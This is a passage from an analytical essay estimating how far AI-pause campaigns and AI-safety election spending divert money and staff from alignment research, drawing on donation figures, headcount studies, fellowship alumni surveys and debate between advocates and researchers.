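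This puts displacement at $0.3 million to $1.1 million, or about 10% to 40% of the PauseAI groups' traceable income. The low end would be lower if SFF's donors increased their giving to make room for PauseAI. The estimate excludes any new donors the campaigns may have brought to research funding.

If the same percentages apply to ControlAI, it costs research between $0.4 million and $4 million a year at its present size, and would cost $5 million to $20 million a year if it reached its target. ControlAI prefers large gifts, which is a reason to favour the higher figures.

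All these sums are small compared with the budget of a single well-funded research group. METR had income of $13.6 million in 2024 and spent $8.2 million, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Its income was 47 times that of PauseAI US in the same year, and its $5.4 million surplus was nearly twice the traceable income of all three PauseAI groups over the whole period. But if ControlAI reached $50 million, it would have about six times what METR spent in 2024.

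### Money for elections

In 2026, donors who care about AI safety spent much more on elections than on the pause groups. The main recipient was Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that advocates safety rules, transparency and stronger oversight of AI. It does not campaign for a pause, so its work counts as other AI policy advocacy.

Public First Action is tied to three super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC supports both. Former members of Congress lead the two partisan committees, according to the newsletter Citation Needed, which tracks the industry's political spending.

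Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 (*Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, Bloomberg Government, 2026) and was its only disclosed donor that month (*The AI influence network's power players*, Axios, 2026). By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic had given nothing more (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, Axios, 2026). Other donors must therefore have given about $60 million, and the group does not have to name them.

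Official filings are of limited help in identifying research donors. Super PACs must list their donors, but when Public First Action gives money to one, the filing lists Public First Action and not the people who gave to it. A research donor could therefore give Public First Action $10 million without appearing in the super PAC's filings.

Direct gifts to candidates are public, and the law limits their size. In this cycle, a person could give a candidate $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. If 1,000 people who care about AI safety had each given one candidate the full $7,000, the total would have been $7 million, more than twice the PauseAI groups' traceable income. US law also bars foreign citizens without permanent residence from giving to candidates or super PACs, which probably rules out Tallinn.

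Only part of the $80 million shows up as election spending. In the first quarter, Public First PAC sent $740,000 to the Democratic committee and $300,000 to the Republican one, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The filings also showed nearly $470,000 of support for Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Citation Needed later counted $23.3 million of election spending across 205 items. This was more than the $12.9 million its tracker showed the three committees raising, probably because super PACs must report spending sooner than income. Public First Action may have spent the rest of the $80 million on lobbying or advertising, or kept it.

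Even so, election money probably displaces more research funding than the pause groups do. The $60 million from undisclosed donors is five to ten times what the four pause groups seem likely to raise in 2026, if ControlAI's budget is between $4 million and $10 million. It would displace less than the groups do only if its s were below a tenth to a fifth of theirs. If its s were between 0.1 and 0.4, the range estimated for PauseAI, research would lose $6 million to $24 million.

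The value of s may be lower for this money. Public First Action's organisers attribute the surge in donations to anger at the AI industry's election spending. They have an interest in presenting their support as a popular backlash, but if they are right, many donors were responding to a political fight and would not have considered funding alignment research. But a group that raises $60 million in a few months must have some very rich supporters, and very rich people who care about AI safety often fund research already.

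Anthropic's $20 million donation is a separate case because the company pays its own staff to do alignment research. It could have spent the money on that research, but a company of its size is unlikely to have cut its research budget to make the donation.

The industry's political groups do not draw on research donors in the same way. Leading the Future, a super PAC that wants lighter regulation, had raised more than $125 million by February from backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. At the end of June it still had $31.5 million after sending $20 million to its affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Innovation Council Action planned to score legislators on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to back.

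This spending still affects research indirectly by giving safety donors a reason to match it. A pause group can use only as much money as its staff can manage, but an election campaign can always justify spending more if its opponents do. ControlAI's team expects its own growth to provoke little extra lobbying, since AI companies already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on influence. Public First Action can't count on that, and if the industry spends more in 2028, donors who also fund research may be asked for much more money.

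## Headcounts and career records

Donations leave at least some public record, but usually nobody records when a researcher takes a job with a campaign group. The evidence on people comes mainly from two estimates of the field's size, follow-up surveys of former trainees, and figures on how many people apply for research places.

The fullest estimate, from Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (September 2025), is about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. An FTE is one person's full working time, so two half-time staff count as one. His 2022 *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

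McAleese listed organisations and used team pages, LinkedIn and publications to estimate how many people at each worked on safety. He calls the results intuitive guesses. The 2025 technical list has 67 active organisations with a total of 604 full-time equivalents. They range from the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50, down to researchers who work alone.

### The falling technical share

On these figures, technical staff doubled in three years, from 300 to 600. Their share of the field fell from 75% (300 of 400) to about 55% (600 of 1,100) because non-technical staff grew fivefold, from 100 to 500. Technical research would have needed 1,500 people to keep its 75% share alongside 500 non-technical staff.

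The technical share doesn't show how many people left research, or never entered it, because of other jobs. Consider two cases in which research has 600 people and the technical share is 55%. If none of the 400 extra non-technical staff would otherwise have been researchers, research has lost nobody. If 100 of them would have been researchers, and nobody took their places, research would have had 700 people without the policy jobs.

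Much of the fall may also come from changes in what McAleese counted. His 2022 technical figure included 80 people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers, doctoral students and trainees, and the 2025 list has few such people. The 2022 non-technical list consisted mostly of research groups and had almost no campaigners. It also left out twelve organisations that already existed, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute. Those twelve account for 123 FTEs in the 2025 list, about a quarter of its non-technical total.

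One remedy is to use the 2025 lists for both years and to count, for 2022, only the organisations that existed then.

| Basis | Technical 2022 | Non-technical 2022 | Technical share 2022 | Technical share 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's rounded figures | 300 | 100 | 75% | 55% |
| His figures before rounding | 277 | 86 | 76% | 55% |
| 2025 lists used for both years | 386 | 294 | 57% | 55% |

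On the last basis, the technical share barely changed. This method assumes that every organisation had its 2025 staff in 2022, so it overstates both 2022 totals. The share would also be wrong if technical groups had grown much faster or slower than the others. Still, this estimate makes the drop of 20 percentage points look doubtful.

The growth in technical research is easier to believe. Technical organisations founded since the start of 2023 had 243 FTEs by 2025, and the three that closed in that time had 25. Some of the 243 must have come from older groups, but the new organisations did not exist in 2022, so a longer list can't explain their headcount.

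McAleese's 2022 forecast provides a rough test of whether the campaigns slowed that growth. It used data from before PauseAI and ControlAI existed and predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. The new count is 604, which is 25% higher. If the campaigns had badly drained research, one might expect the count to be below the forecast. However, about 140 of the 604 work at older organisations that the 2022 list omitted, and without them the count would be slightly below the forecast. Research funding also grew in those years, which could have hidden a loss. The comparison probably rules out a collapse, but it is weak evidence on whether research lost a few dozen people.

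### What the count misses

Several readers told McAleese that he had counted only people at AI safety organisations. His count would miss an academic who spends all her time on safety but works in an ordinary computer science department. Readers also found mistakes in his figures for particular organisations. He listed 10 technical staff at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but someone who works there estimated about 18. He listed 30 people on Google DeepMind's safety team, which probably had more than 40. He listed 25 non-technical staff at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but the centre covers so many subjects that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the most powerful AI systems. All three corrections would raise the technical share.

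Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the numbers for earlier years. If that pattern continued, the 2025 figure could be too low by 50% to 100%. Part of the pattern comes from a change in McAleese's model. The old version assumed organisations grew steadily from one person, while the new one treats them as having had their present size since the day they opened.

The figures for AI companies could change the result most. McAleese puts the combined technical safety staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at 85. In March, Olson (2026) published a rough estimate of the companies' safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at those three companies and xAI, or 3.4% of their combined workforce. If all 373 did technical work, the technical total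 would rise to about 890 and its share to 64%. But the column doesn't define "safety", and its count may include people who work on other problems, such as harm to users' mental health.

No full count for 2026 seems to exist, but published papers give some idea of the trend. Three leading machine-learning conferences accepted 744 AI safety papers in 2025, and the two held by summer 2026 accepted 999, based on a language model's reading of every title and abstract. Safety's share of all accepted papers rose from 6.1% to 8.3%. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available text, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organisation or funder. The search could have missed some links, so 150 is a minimum, but it suggests that much of the growth is outside the organisations on McAleese's list. Papers lag behind staffing, so a researcher who left in the spring may still have a paper at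 a summer conference.

### How many people work on pause campaigns

McAleese's non-technical list includes very different kinds of work. The European AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's AI standards centre account for 85 of the list's FTEs. He labels nine organisations, which together have 79 FTEs, as advocacy, but several of them do not campaign for a pause.

The pause groups have only 35 people, with 20 at PauseAI, 10 at ControlAI and 5 at MIRI. The PauseAI figure looks high and probably includes volunteers. Paying 20 people $50,000 each would cost $1 million a year, more than PauseAI Global raised in its first three years.

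The direct loss to research in 2025 was at most the equivalent of about 6% of its 604 FTEs. That figure assumes that all 35 would otherwise have been technical researchers and that no one replaced them. The true loss must have been much smaller, because many campaigners have no background in machine learning. ControlAI's plan to spend $50 million a year would raise the maximum, since part of that money would pay for many more staff.

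Campaigns can also have large effects with very few people. A single ControlAI employee assembled a cross-party group of Canadian MPs who publicly backed ControlAI's statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. A campaign's influence on politicians is therefore a poor guide to how many people it has drawn from other work.

A loss that is small for the whole field may be serious for one kind of research. McAleese's list includes three active groups, with eight FTEs in total, in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason. MIRI's technical team, which closed in 2024, had ten. Those ten were a small part of the whole field but more than half of the specialists in agent foundations.

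Chi Nguyen has argued that almost nobody in AI safety works on alignment in the strict sense. PulseAugur's *AI safety community focuses little on core alignment research*, a machine-written summary of her post, lists exceptions that include the Alignment Research Center, a new group called Sequent and some researchers connected with Google DeepMind and Berkeley. If she is right, the total of 600 technical staff is the wrong denominator for someone who cares mainly about that work. A loss of five people would take less than 1% of the technical field but a sixth of a group of 30.

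### Green-Lowe's count of researchers and advocates

Green-Lowe bases his staffing argument on his own 2025 count of AI governance staff in the United States, which he made while his advocacy group was short of money. He found 202.5 full-time-equivalent (FTE) researchers and 55.75 FTE advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1.

Green-Lowe worked from public websites and LinkedIn. He counted people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" and "policy analyst" as researchers, and those with titles such as "communications director" and "government relations associate" as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. A job title can mislead, since a policy analyst may spend a day a week briefing congressional staff.

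He tried to allow for this. If every researcher spent a tenth of her time on advocacy, at half the effectiveness of a specialist, the ratio of researchers to advocates would fall to a little under 3 to 1. He also left out the ten people at his own organisation, because he expected most of them to leave the field when the organisation's money ran out. Counting them as advocates and making the same allowance for researchers lowers the ratio to about 2.4 to 1. He excluded all 22 staff of Epoch AI as well, and adding them to his original count of researchers raises the ratio to 4 to 1. Researchers outnumber advocates under any of these choices, but the size of the gap depends on decisions that few people can check.

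Green-Lowe has not published his list of names. He says that some organisations prefer to keep a low profile and that a public list would distract from his argument. He decides case by case whether to share it with people who have a specific concern. Anyone could repeat the count from public sources, but without the list they could not tell which of their classifications differed from his.

The count provides very little information about alignment research because Green-Lowe excluded technical researchers. He also did not record how many of the advocates wanted a pause. If all 56 did, and all had come from technical research, they would equal about 9% of McAleese's technical total. But many presumably lobby for milder rules or came from other kinds of political work.

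### Where trainees go

Training programmes are a good place to look for people being drawn away from alignment research, because their alumni are early in their careers and can still choose between research, policy and campaigning. The largest source, *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* (Clay, 2025), collected 647 profiles of current fellows and alumni from nine research, policy and journalism fellowships. About a third came from MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors.

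| Programme | People covered | How complete | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine fellowships, Clay | 647 | People who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn | About 80% work in AI safety |
| MATS, 2024 survey | 72 | 46% of alumni from the first four programmes | 78% do alignment research |
| MATS, 2025 survey | 123 | Volunteers, a little over a quarter of alumni | 50% to 80% or more work at safety organisations |
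| BlueDot alignment course | 342 | Application records, then a later check | Share in AI safety rose from 5% to 37% |
| ML4Good | About 400 | The founder's own figure | About 150 work in the field |

None of these results separates campaigning from other work. Clay found that most alumni working in AI safety are at nonprofits, but that category includes alignment laboratories, think tanks and PauseAI. He used AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted as working in AI safety. He calls the 80% figure directional.

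The 2024 MATS survey is the most useful for this question because it reports alignment research separately. Of the 72 people who answered, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or in controlling AI systems, and 29% did alignment research independently. One person worked on making AI more capable. That leaves about 15 people for everything else, including study, policy, campaigning and unrelated jobs.

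The missing answers matter more than those 15 people. About 157 people had completed the programmes, and 85 of them did not respond. The share of alumni still in alignment research could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if all 85 had left, to 90%, if all had stayed. The true figure is probably closer to 90% than to 36%, but people who have left the field have less reason to answer their old programme's survey.

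The 2025 survey is harder to interpret. MATS (2026) received 123 replies. *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, puts the total number of alumni at about 446. The analysis describes the sample as heavily skewed towards successful alumni. Its breakdown by year of training places nearly everyone in some groups at both a safety organisation and a leading AI company, so the two columns cannot represent separate jobs. The analysis does not list campaigning as a type of employer.

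BlueDot's course shows how many people can enter the field from outside it. Only 18 of the 342 people offered places were already working on AI safety. Longterm Wiki gives a later figure of 37% in full-time AI safety work, or about 127 people if that applies to all 342. Some of them would have entered the field anyway, since they had already chosen to apply for a course on alignment. ML4Good's founder has an interest in presenting his programme as a success. The employers he mentions are the EU AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and MATS, none of which campaigns for a pause.

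Clay's data also include moves between programmes, with 77 across the ten strongest connections he found. Only the ten moves between MATS and either ERA or Talos look like possible crossings between technical research and policy, and Clay does not give their direction. Most of the rest were between two technical programmes or two governance programmes, so people who join a second programme seem mostly to stay in the same field. This is weak evidence about campaigning, which has few fellowships of its own and may recruit people directly.

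AI companies may draw more trainees away from alignment research than pause campaigns do. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the people in his data, or around 30, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. That is nearly as many people as McAleese lists at all the pause groups combined, and Clay's data cover only some of the alumni of nine programmes. MATS has elsewhere reported that eight of its alumni work in safety for every one who works on AI capabilities, which suggests that more go to the companies than the one person counted in its 2024 survey. A trainee who turns down a campaign job might therefore join a company's product team instead of an alignment laboratory.

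### Known moves between research and campaigning

Well-known departures from AI companies often did not take people away from alignment research. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers, but alignment had not been his job. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and went on to lead the AI Futures Project, which McAleese classes as advocacy. He had worked on governance at OpenAI, so he moved from one kind of non-technical work to another.

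Other career moves fit the complaint more closely. The founder of ML4Good now runs CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs policymakers on the risks of AI. He reports seeing more and more people with technical backgrounds join advocacy organisations, but he gives no numbers, and he wants more people to join them. His own move is also ambiguous, because ML4Good is a field-building programme that trains people. If someone else now runs the training equally well, research may have lost nothing.

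*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists the Longitude DC Intensive, a new programme for technical people moving into policy. Its graduates may become civil servants or think-tank analysts and never join a campaign. The map also lists M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, which could bring experienced people into technical safety work.

Examples of people who entered alignment research through a campaign are hard to find, but there may be some. Someone who first heard about AI risk at a protest, took an online course and joined a laboratory two years later would probably list only the course on LinkedIn. The published results from MATS, BlueDot and Clay do not identify such people either. The records are therefore more likely to show a well-known researcher leaving for a campaign than an unknown student arriving because of one.

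Some people do both pause advocacy and alignment research. For example, one member of PauseAI UK's board is an alignment researcher. If that person spends two hours of a 40-hour work week on the board, research loses 0.05 FTE, but it may lose nothing if they do the board work in the evening. A headcount would not show the overlap in either case because it counts each person under a single employer.

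### How easily can research groups replace people?

The chance that someone equally good fills a vacated research post, p in the earlier formula, depends heavily on seniority.

Programmes get far more applicants for junior places than they can accept. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, or about 18 per place. Around 600 reached the final stage, or five per place. In an older comment, Kidd, who helps run MATS, put the acceptance rate at about 15% and said many rejected applicants were already very proficient researchers or engineers. If one successful applicant had gone to PauseAI instead, MATS could have offered the place to someone on its waiting list.

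The figure of 18 applicants per place exaggerates the supply, because many people apply to several programmes. Suppose five programmes each offer 120 places and the same 2,200 people apply to all of them. Each programme reports 18 applicants per place, but there are only 3.7 people for each place overall. Even at that ratio, the first person rejected is probably not much worse than the last one accepted. Selection methods predict job performance only moderately well, so programmes will sometimes reject the better candidate.

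An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, more than three times the number of technical staff McAleese counted in 2025. Unless the field grows very quickly, many of them will not find research jobs, so p is probably high for a junior researcher's job. If a junior researcher leaves to campaign, the main loss to research may be the months her employer spends hiring and training a replacement.

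Senior researchers are much harder to replace. MATS interviewed people who hire for AI safety organisations, mostly in technical work, and found that a shortage of experienced researchers makes employers extremely selective. Laboratories have few people who can supervise beginners, so they look for candidates who can already work independently. Research managers are especially scarce. MATS describes these results as a synthesis of impressions, and it has a stake in how employers see the need for training. Still, the findings are consistent with the large number of junior applicants.

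Losing a senior researcher can also reduce the number of new researchers. MATS matches about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. If a mentor left for a campaign, the programme might therefore lose two or three training places over two rounds, unless other mentors took on more fellows. If about 80% of those fellows would have stayed in the field, it would lose around two future researchers in addition to the mentor's own work.

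For a sense of scale, suppose that a quarter of the 35 people at the pause groups would otherwise have been technical researchers.

| Who would have been in research | Assumed p | Researchers lost | Share of 604 FTEs | New researchers needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1% | One per 40 campaigners |
| Seniors | 0.2 | 7 | 1.2% | One per 5 campaigners |

The quarter and both values of p are guesses, and the table leaves out mentoring. The table still shows that seniority matters as much as the number of people who move. A pause group that hires recent graduates could easily make up for the loss to research by inspiring a few students to study alignment. One that hires laboratory heads would have to bring in many more people, who would need years to reach the same level.

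Campaigns may also compete with research for staff who do neither alignment work nor campaigning. AI safety groups struggle to find experienced heads of operations, who manage hiring, contracts and finances, and a laboratory without one may be unable to grow. If ControlAI hires a head of operations whom a laboratory also wanted, the laboratory might have to delay hiring several researchers. A search for scientists who became campaigners would miss this loss, because no researcher would have changed jobs.

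Policy work and alignment research probably overlap most in their demand for people who understand both machine learning and government. Policy organisations seem to want these people badly, although there is little public information on their hiring. Green-Lowe thinks that the best advocates are usually extroverts who enjoy meeting strangers, and that few researchers have those traits. If so, most alignment researchers would not be strong candidates for campaign jobs or very interested in them. The exceptions could still be valuable to a campaign, which may particularly want a respected scientist to speak to legislators.

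### Measuring the net effect

A proper estimate would need to follow the same people over time. Someone could list all technical staff at the main organisations on one date, then check every year who had left and where they had gone. The list would have to be nearly complete. If six of 604 researchers (1%) left for pause campaigns each year, a survey with MATS's 46% response rate would find about three of them, and one person more or less would change the estimate by a third.

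Campaign groups already hold some of the information needed to estimate how many of their staff would otherwise be in research. When ControlAI fills a post, it could keep in touch with the candidates who came second and third. Because they resemble the person hired, their later careers suggest what that person would have done without the job. If 4 of 40 runners-up were doing alignment research a year later, a reasonable estimate would be that a tenth of the people hired would otherwise have been doing it too.

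When a researcher leaves, laboratories could also record how long the post stays empty, whether the replacement comes from outside alignment research, and how the replacement's work compares with the predecessor's after a year. They would need to report junior and senior posts separately, because an average would hide the difference between a vacancy with hundreds of good applicants and one with two.

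Pause advocacy's effect on new entrants is the hardest to measure. Training programmes could ask every applicant what first made them consider AI safety and whether a protest, campaign video or politician's speech played a role. But people often misremember this, and someone who credits a campaign might have found the field a few months later anyway. A better test would compare applications from similar cities before and after a pause group started work in only some of them, then check several years later how many applicants had become researchers.

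## What funders, leaders and researchers say

Several organisations have asked people in the field where more money and staff should go, which is much quicker than tracking researchers' careers for years. The answers are opinions about the next grant or hire. Even if everyone wanted more campaigning, that would not show how much money or staff campaigns take from alignment research, if any.

### The leaders' survey

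In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security filled in a survey about risks and priorities. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small meeting for people who lead work on catastrophic risks. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%.

The organisers listed 14 sub-fields and asked people to choose up to three that were "most important to direct significantly more resources to". Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked highest, followed by relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth of the 14, chosen by about nine of the 58 people who answered (15%). If everyone used all three choices, the average sub-field got about 12 votes, so research was below average.

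Respondents also rated whether the field should put more or less into each kind of risk, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). The danger that a small group uses AI to seize power permanently scored highest, at +0.78. AI systems taking over against human wishes, the danger that alignment research mainly addresses, scored −0.14. Almost all of that negative score came from respondents who expected human-level AI after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards putting more into it.

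This doesn't mean that the leaders would spend more on advocacy than on research. Someone who thinks research should get 70% of the money, and believes it now gets 85%, would vote for advocacy. Research's share could also fall to 70% without a cut to its funding. If the total budget grew from $100 million to $200 million, advocacy could go from $10 million to $40 million while research went from $85 million to $140 million, or 70% of the new total.

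Respondents seem to have read the question about risks in two ways. One critic of the survey guessed that some people wanted every area to grow, while others assumed a fixed total and felt they had to mark something down. A mixture of the two could easily produce a score of −0.14.

The survey also provides little evidence about pause advocacy in particular. It had no category for slowing or pausing AI, and "advocacy" could mean lobbying for safety tests. One of the 59 respondents wanted a category for slowing or pausing AI and would have marked it "much more".

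The same critic objected that the organisers had invited people who largely agreed with one another, and had given them reading that promoted concern about human power grabs. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before doing the reading. Another commenter named five schools of thought the Summit might have missed, including those of PauseAI, MIRI and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought two or three of the five were decently represented. More PauseAI supporters would presumably have raised the vote for advocacy, and more academics might have done the same for research.

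The people who answered also lead organisations that need money. The head of a policy group has an incentive to believe that policy work deserves more funding, and nobody outside the Summit can check how many of the 59 led such groups.

Attendees who wrote memos for the meeting broadly agreed that the field is shorter of talent than of money. If they are right, a campaign may harm research more by hiring a good researcher than by winning a grant from a donor who funds research.

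### What employers look for

A survey of employers gives some idea of whether campaigns and laboratories want the same people. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarises the survey, which was run by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Employers said the hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI, and they did not list research ability.

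MATS's finding that senior researchers are scarce came from 23 interviews, a minority of them with governance employers. These employers complained that many technically strong candidates do not understand how government works. Such candidates may not know which agencies exist or how regulations are made, and the employers thought people learn much of this only by working in government. They also wanted people who can accept partial wins and get on with those who disagree with them.

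This fits Green-Lowe's view that few researchers have the traits of a good advocate. But Barnes says one to three years of general policy experience is plenty for an AI policy job, so a determined researcher could make the move by giving up those years of research.

Job advertisements support the same conclusion. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of vacancies on the 80,000 Hours job board. For leadership posts, employers most often wanted management skills combined with operations, strategy or policy, and research skills mattered much less. An advertisement is somewhat better evidence than an interview because the employer is offering to pay for the skills listed. But it shows only what the employer hoped to find, and one organisation may advertise the same hard-to-fill post several times.

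Campaigns and laboratories both want people who can work without supervision. BlueDot interviewed more than ten hiring managers across research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers' main difficulty was finding people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk. Someone like that could probably run either a research project or a campaign.

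The effect of losing researchers to campaigns may change as AI takes over more routine research. MATS's interviewees expected less demand for junior technical staff within two to five years, and more for people with good judgement about what to work on. Research would then suffer even less than it does now when a junior researcher leaves for a campaign, but more when a senior one does.

MATS, BlueDot and 80,000 Hours all have an interest in these results, since a finding that employers can't get the people they need helps them raise money. MATS thanks Coefficient Giving, SFF and Longview for donations, so it also depends on funders that pay for a good deal of alignment research.

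### Researchers' views of a pause

No published survey seems to cover whether alignment researchers would leave for policy work or campaigning. The closest is an older survey of 124 people in alignment research on whether they supported pausing AI development. Around 55% of those who had published a paper were in favour, compared with around 75% of those who had not.

These figures are very weak evidence of how many people would move, because supporting a pause requires no commitment, whereas joining a campaign means giving up a career. They do suggest that pause groups would find more sympathy among newcomers than among established researchers. If recruits follow the same pattern, research would mostly lose newcomers, who are the easiest to replace. The gap could also have other causes, such as age or working for an AI company.

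### The case that political will is the bottleneck

In the summer of 2026, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie made one of the fullest recent arguments for moving effort towards advocacy. He founded ML4Good and runs CeSIA, a French think tank that would gain if donors agreed with him. He acknowledges this and says readers can treat his position either as a conflict of interest or as two years of data.

Segerie argues that getting companies and governments to adopt existing safety measures would help more than inventing new ones. SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, gave its best score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that copied every good practice found at any of its competitors would score 59%. Governments still don't require firms that make DNA to order to screen for dangerous sequences, although experts have recommended this for years. Segerie also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood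 Research, as saying that AI companies could remove much of the danger by doing about 40 things, none of them very hard.

He thinks the main obstacle is that very few powerful people understand the problem. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met at international forums lack even the most basic grasp of it. In the United States, 40 members of Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but he places only about three at the highest of his levels of awareness. Industry gets much more access than its critics. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with companies, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics.

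Segerie argues that a policymaker may need to hear the same message from several independent people before acting on it. He cites a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, one of the most effective known methods of persuasion, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Funders with research backgrounds tend to see a second group delivering the same message as duplication, which he considers a serious mistake.

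Some of Segerie's evidence is weaker than it first appears. He reported that fewer than 1% of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI mentioned existential risk. A reader checked them with a language model and found that 108, or 7%, raised loss of control or something similar. Segerie replied that loss of control and extinction are different things. That is true, but a policymaker who takes loss of control seriously is already some way towards taking extinction seriously.

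The SaferAI figures also leave more room for research than he suggests. A company that copied every good practice now in use would score 24 points above the current best but still fall 41 points short of full marks. Companies may be able to gain some of those 41 points through effort alone, but the rest may require methods that nobody has invented yet.

Green-Lowe counted 3.6 researchers per advocate in US AI governance. Segerie would like equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. With the same total staff, equal numbers would mean moving about 73 people from research to advocacy, and three advocates per researcher would mean moving about 138. These would all be governance researchers, so alignment laboratories would lose nobody directly. But Segerie also encourages technical researchers to switch, and says that those who do often perform very well on the right team.

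He doesn't want research to stop. He credits it with finding dangers that nobody had thought of, and he accepts that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. He also wants more of some kinds of research, such as experiments that show a model behaving dangerously, and he uses a paper of this kind in all his presentations to policymakers. He is less sure of the solutions he proposes than of his account of the problem.

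He mostly wants advocates to ask for measures short of a pause, such as enforcement of the European Union's existing rules and agreed limits on dangerous AI. A donor he persuaded might give to a think tank like his without considering PauseAI.

### Replies to Segerie

One commenter doubted that existing measures are good enough. He agreed that a decent share of researchers should move to advocacy, but only those outside the top tier, and only if they would be reasonably good at it and have a role to move into. If people followed that advice, research would lose far less than one would expect from the number of departures, because the researchers hardest to replace would stay.

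Another, Jonas, asked what would happen if future systems kept learning after release, since today's safety tests might then miss the danger and years of campaigning for those tests could do harm. Segerie answered that rules requiring outside tests and incident reports are also how people would discover that the methods had stopped working. He said companies will not volunteer evidence that could justify restricting them, so someone has to make them produce it.

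A third commenter recalled that Shlegeris had been talking about AI of roughly human ability, not superintelligence. If so, the list of 40 things supports a narrower claim, that the next dollar might be better spent on advocacy for the systems of the next few years, while much stronger systems remain a research problem.

A professional policy advocate agreed with Segerie overall but warned that repeating the wrong message to the wrong people can make them more hostile. The advocate therefore wanted audience research to grow along with advocacy.

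### Greenblatt's estimates

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. His "Plan D" is roughly the present situation, in which perhaps ten people inside each leading company are trying to put safety measures in place. "Plan A" is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. He originally put the risk at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A.

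Greenblatt replied to Segerie that he now expects a much smaller benefit. His newer figures are about 45% and 19%, a reduction of 26 percentage points, down from 38. Much depends on how well governments carry out the agreement, and a near-ideal version of Plan A would be roughly half as risky.

A donor cannot work out what a campaign is worth from these figures alone, because they only compare two situations. If a campaign raised the chance of Plan A from 5% to 6%, and Plan D happened otherwise, the overall risk would fall by 0.26 percentage points on the newer figures. A research programme would do as much good if it cut the risk under Plan D from 45% to about 44.7%. Greenblatt has not estimated how far a campaign could move the odds, and a donor who thinks it could move them by five percentage points would value it much more than one who thinks it could move them by a tenth of a point.

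Like the pause in the earlier model, Plan A would do less good if campaigns had drawn money and people away from alignment research. If the risk under Plan A were 25% instead of 19%, the same campaign would reduce the overall risk by about 0.2 percentage points, before counting any harm under Plan D.

Greenblatt has less obvious self-interest than most people in this dispute. His employer receives large research grants, so an estimate that makes political action look valuable does not help it raise money.

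### Who makes the grants

In his seven-part series *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe offers an explanation for why funders support so much research. In mid-2025 he looked up the careers of the people handling AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. All five organizations had refused to fund his advocacy group, which later shut down.

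He counted someone as an advocacy expert if they had several years' full-time experience in politics or government, including a job trying to persuade others to take a political position. Only one person clearly qualified. He counted five close calls as half an expert each and ten people with minor experience as 0.15 each, which brought the total to the equivalent of five experts. He used a similar method to count academic-style researchers and got 19, or 3.8 for every advocacy expert.

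The result depends heavily on the five close calls, some of which were vacancies at Longview that nobody had yet filled.

| Treatment of the five close calls | Advocacy experts | Researchers | Researchers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to each side (Green-Lowe's method) | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| All advocacy experts | 7.5 | 16.5 | 2.2 |
| All researchers | 2.5 | 21.5 | 8.6 |

Researchers are the majority in every row. The count excludes SFF's anonymous recommenders and is out of date because Coefficient Giving has been building a new US policy team.

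Green-Lowe also looked for people who had made grants at a traditional foundation before working on AI safety, and found none. One person had spent a decade as a chief development officer at a mainstream charity, a job that is mostly about raising money. A few others had worked at ordinary nonprofits in different roles.

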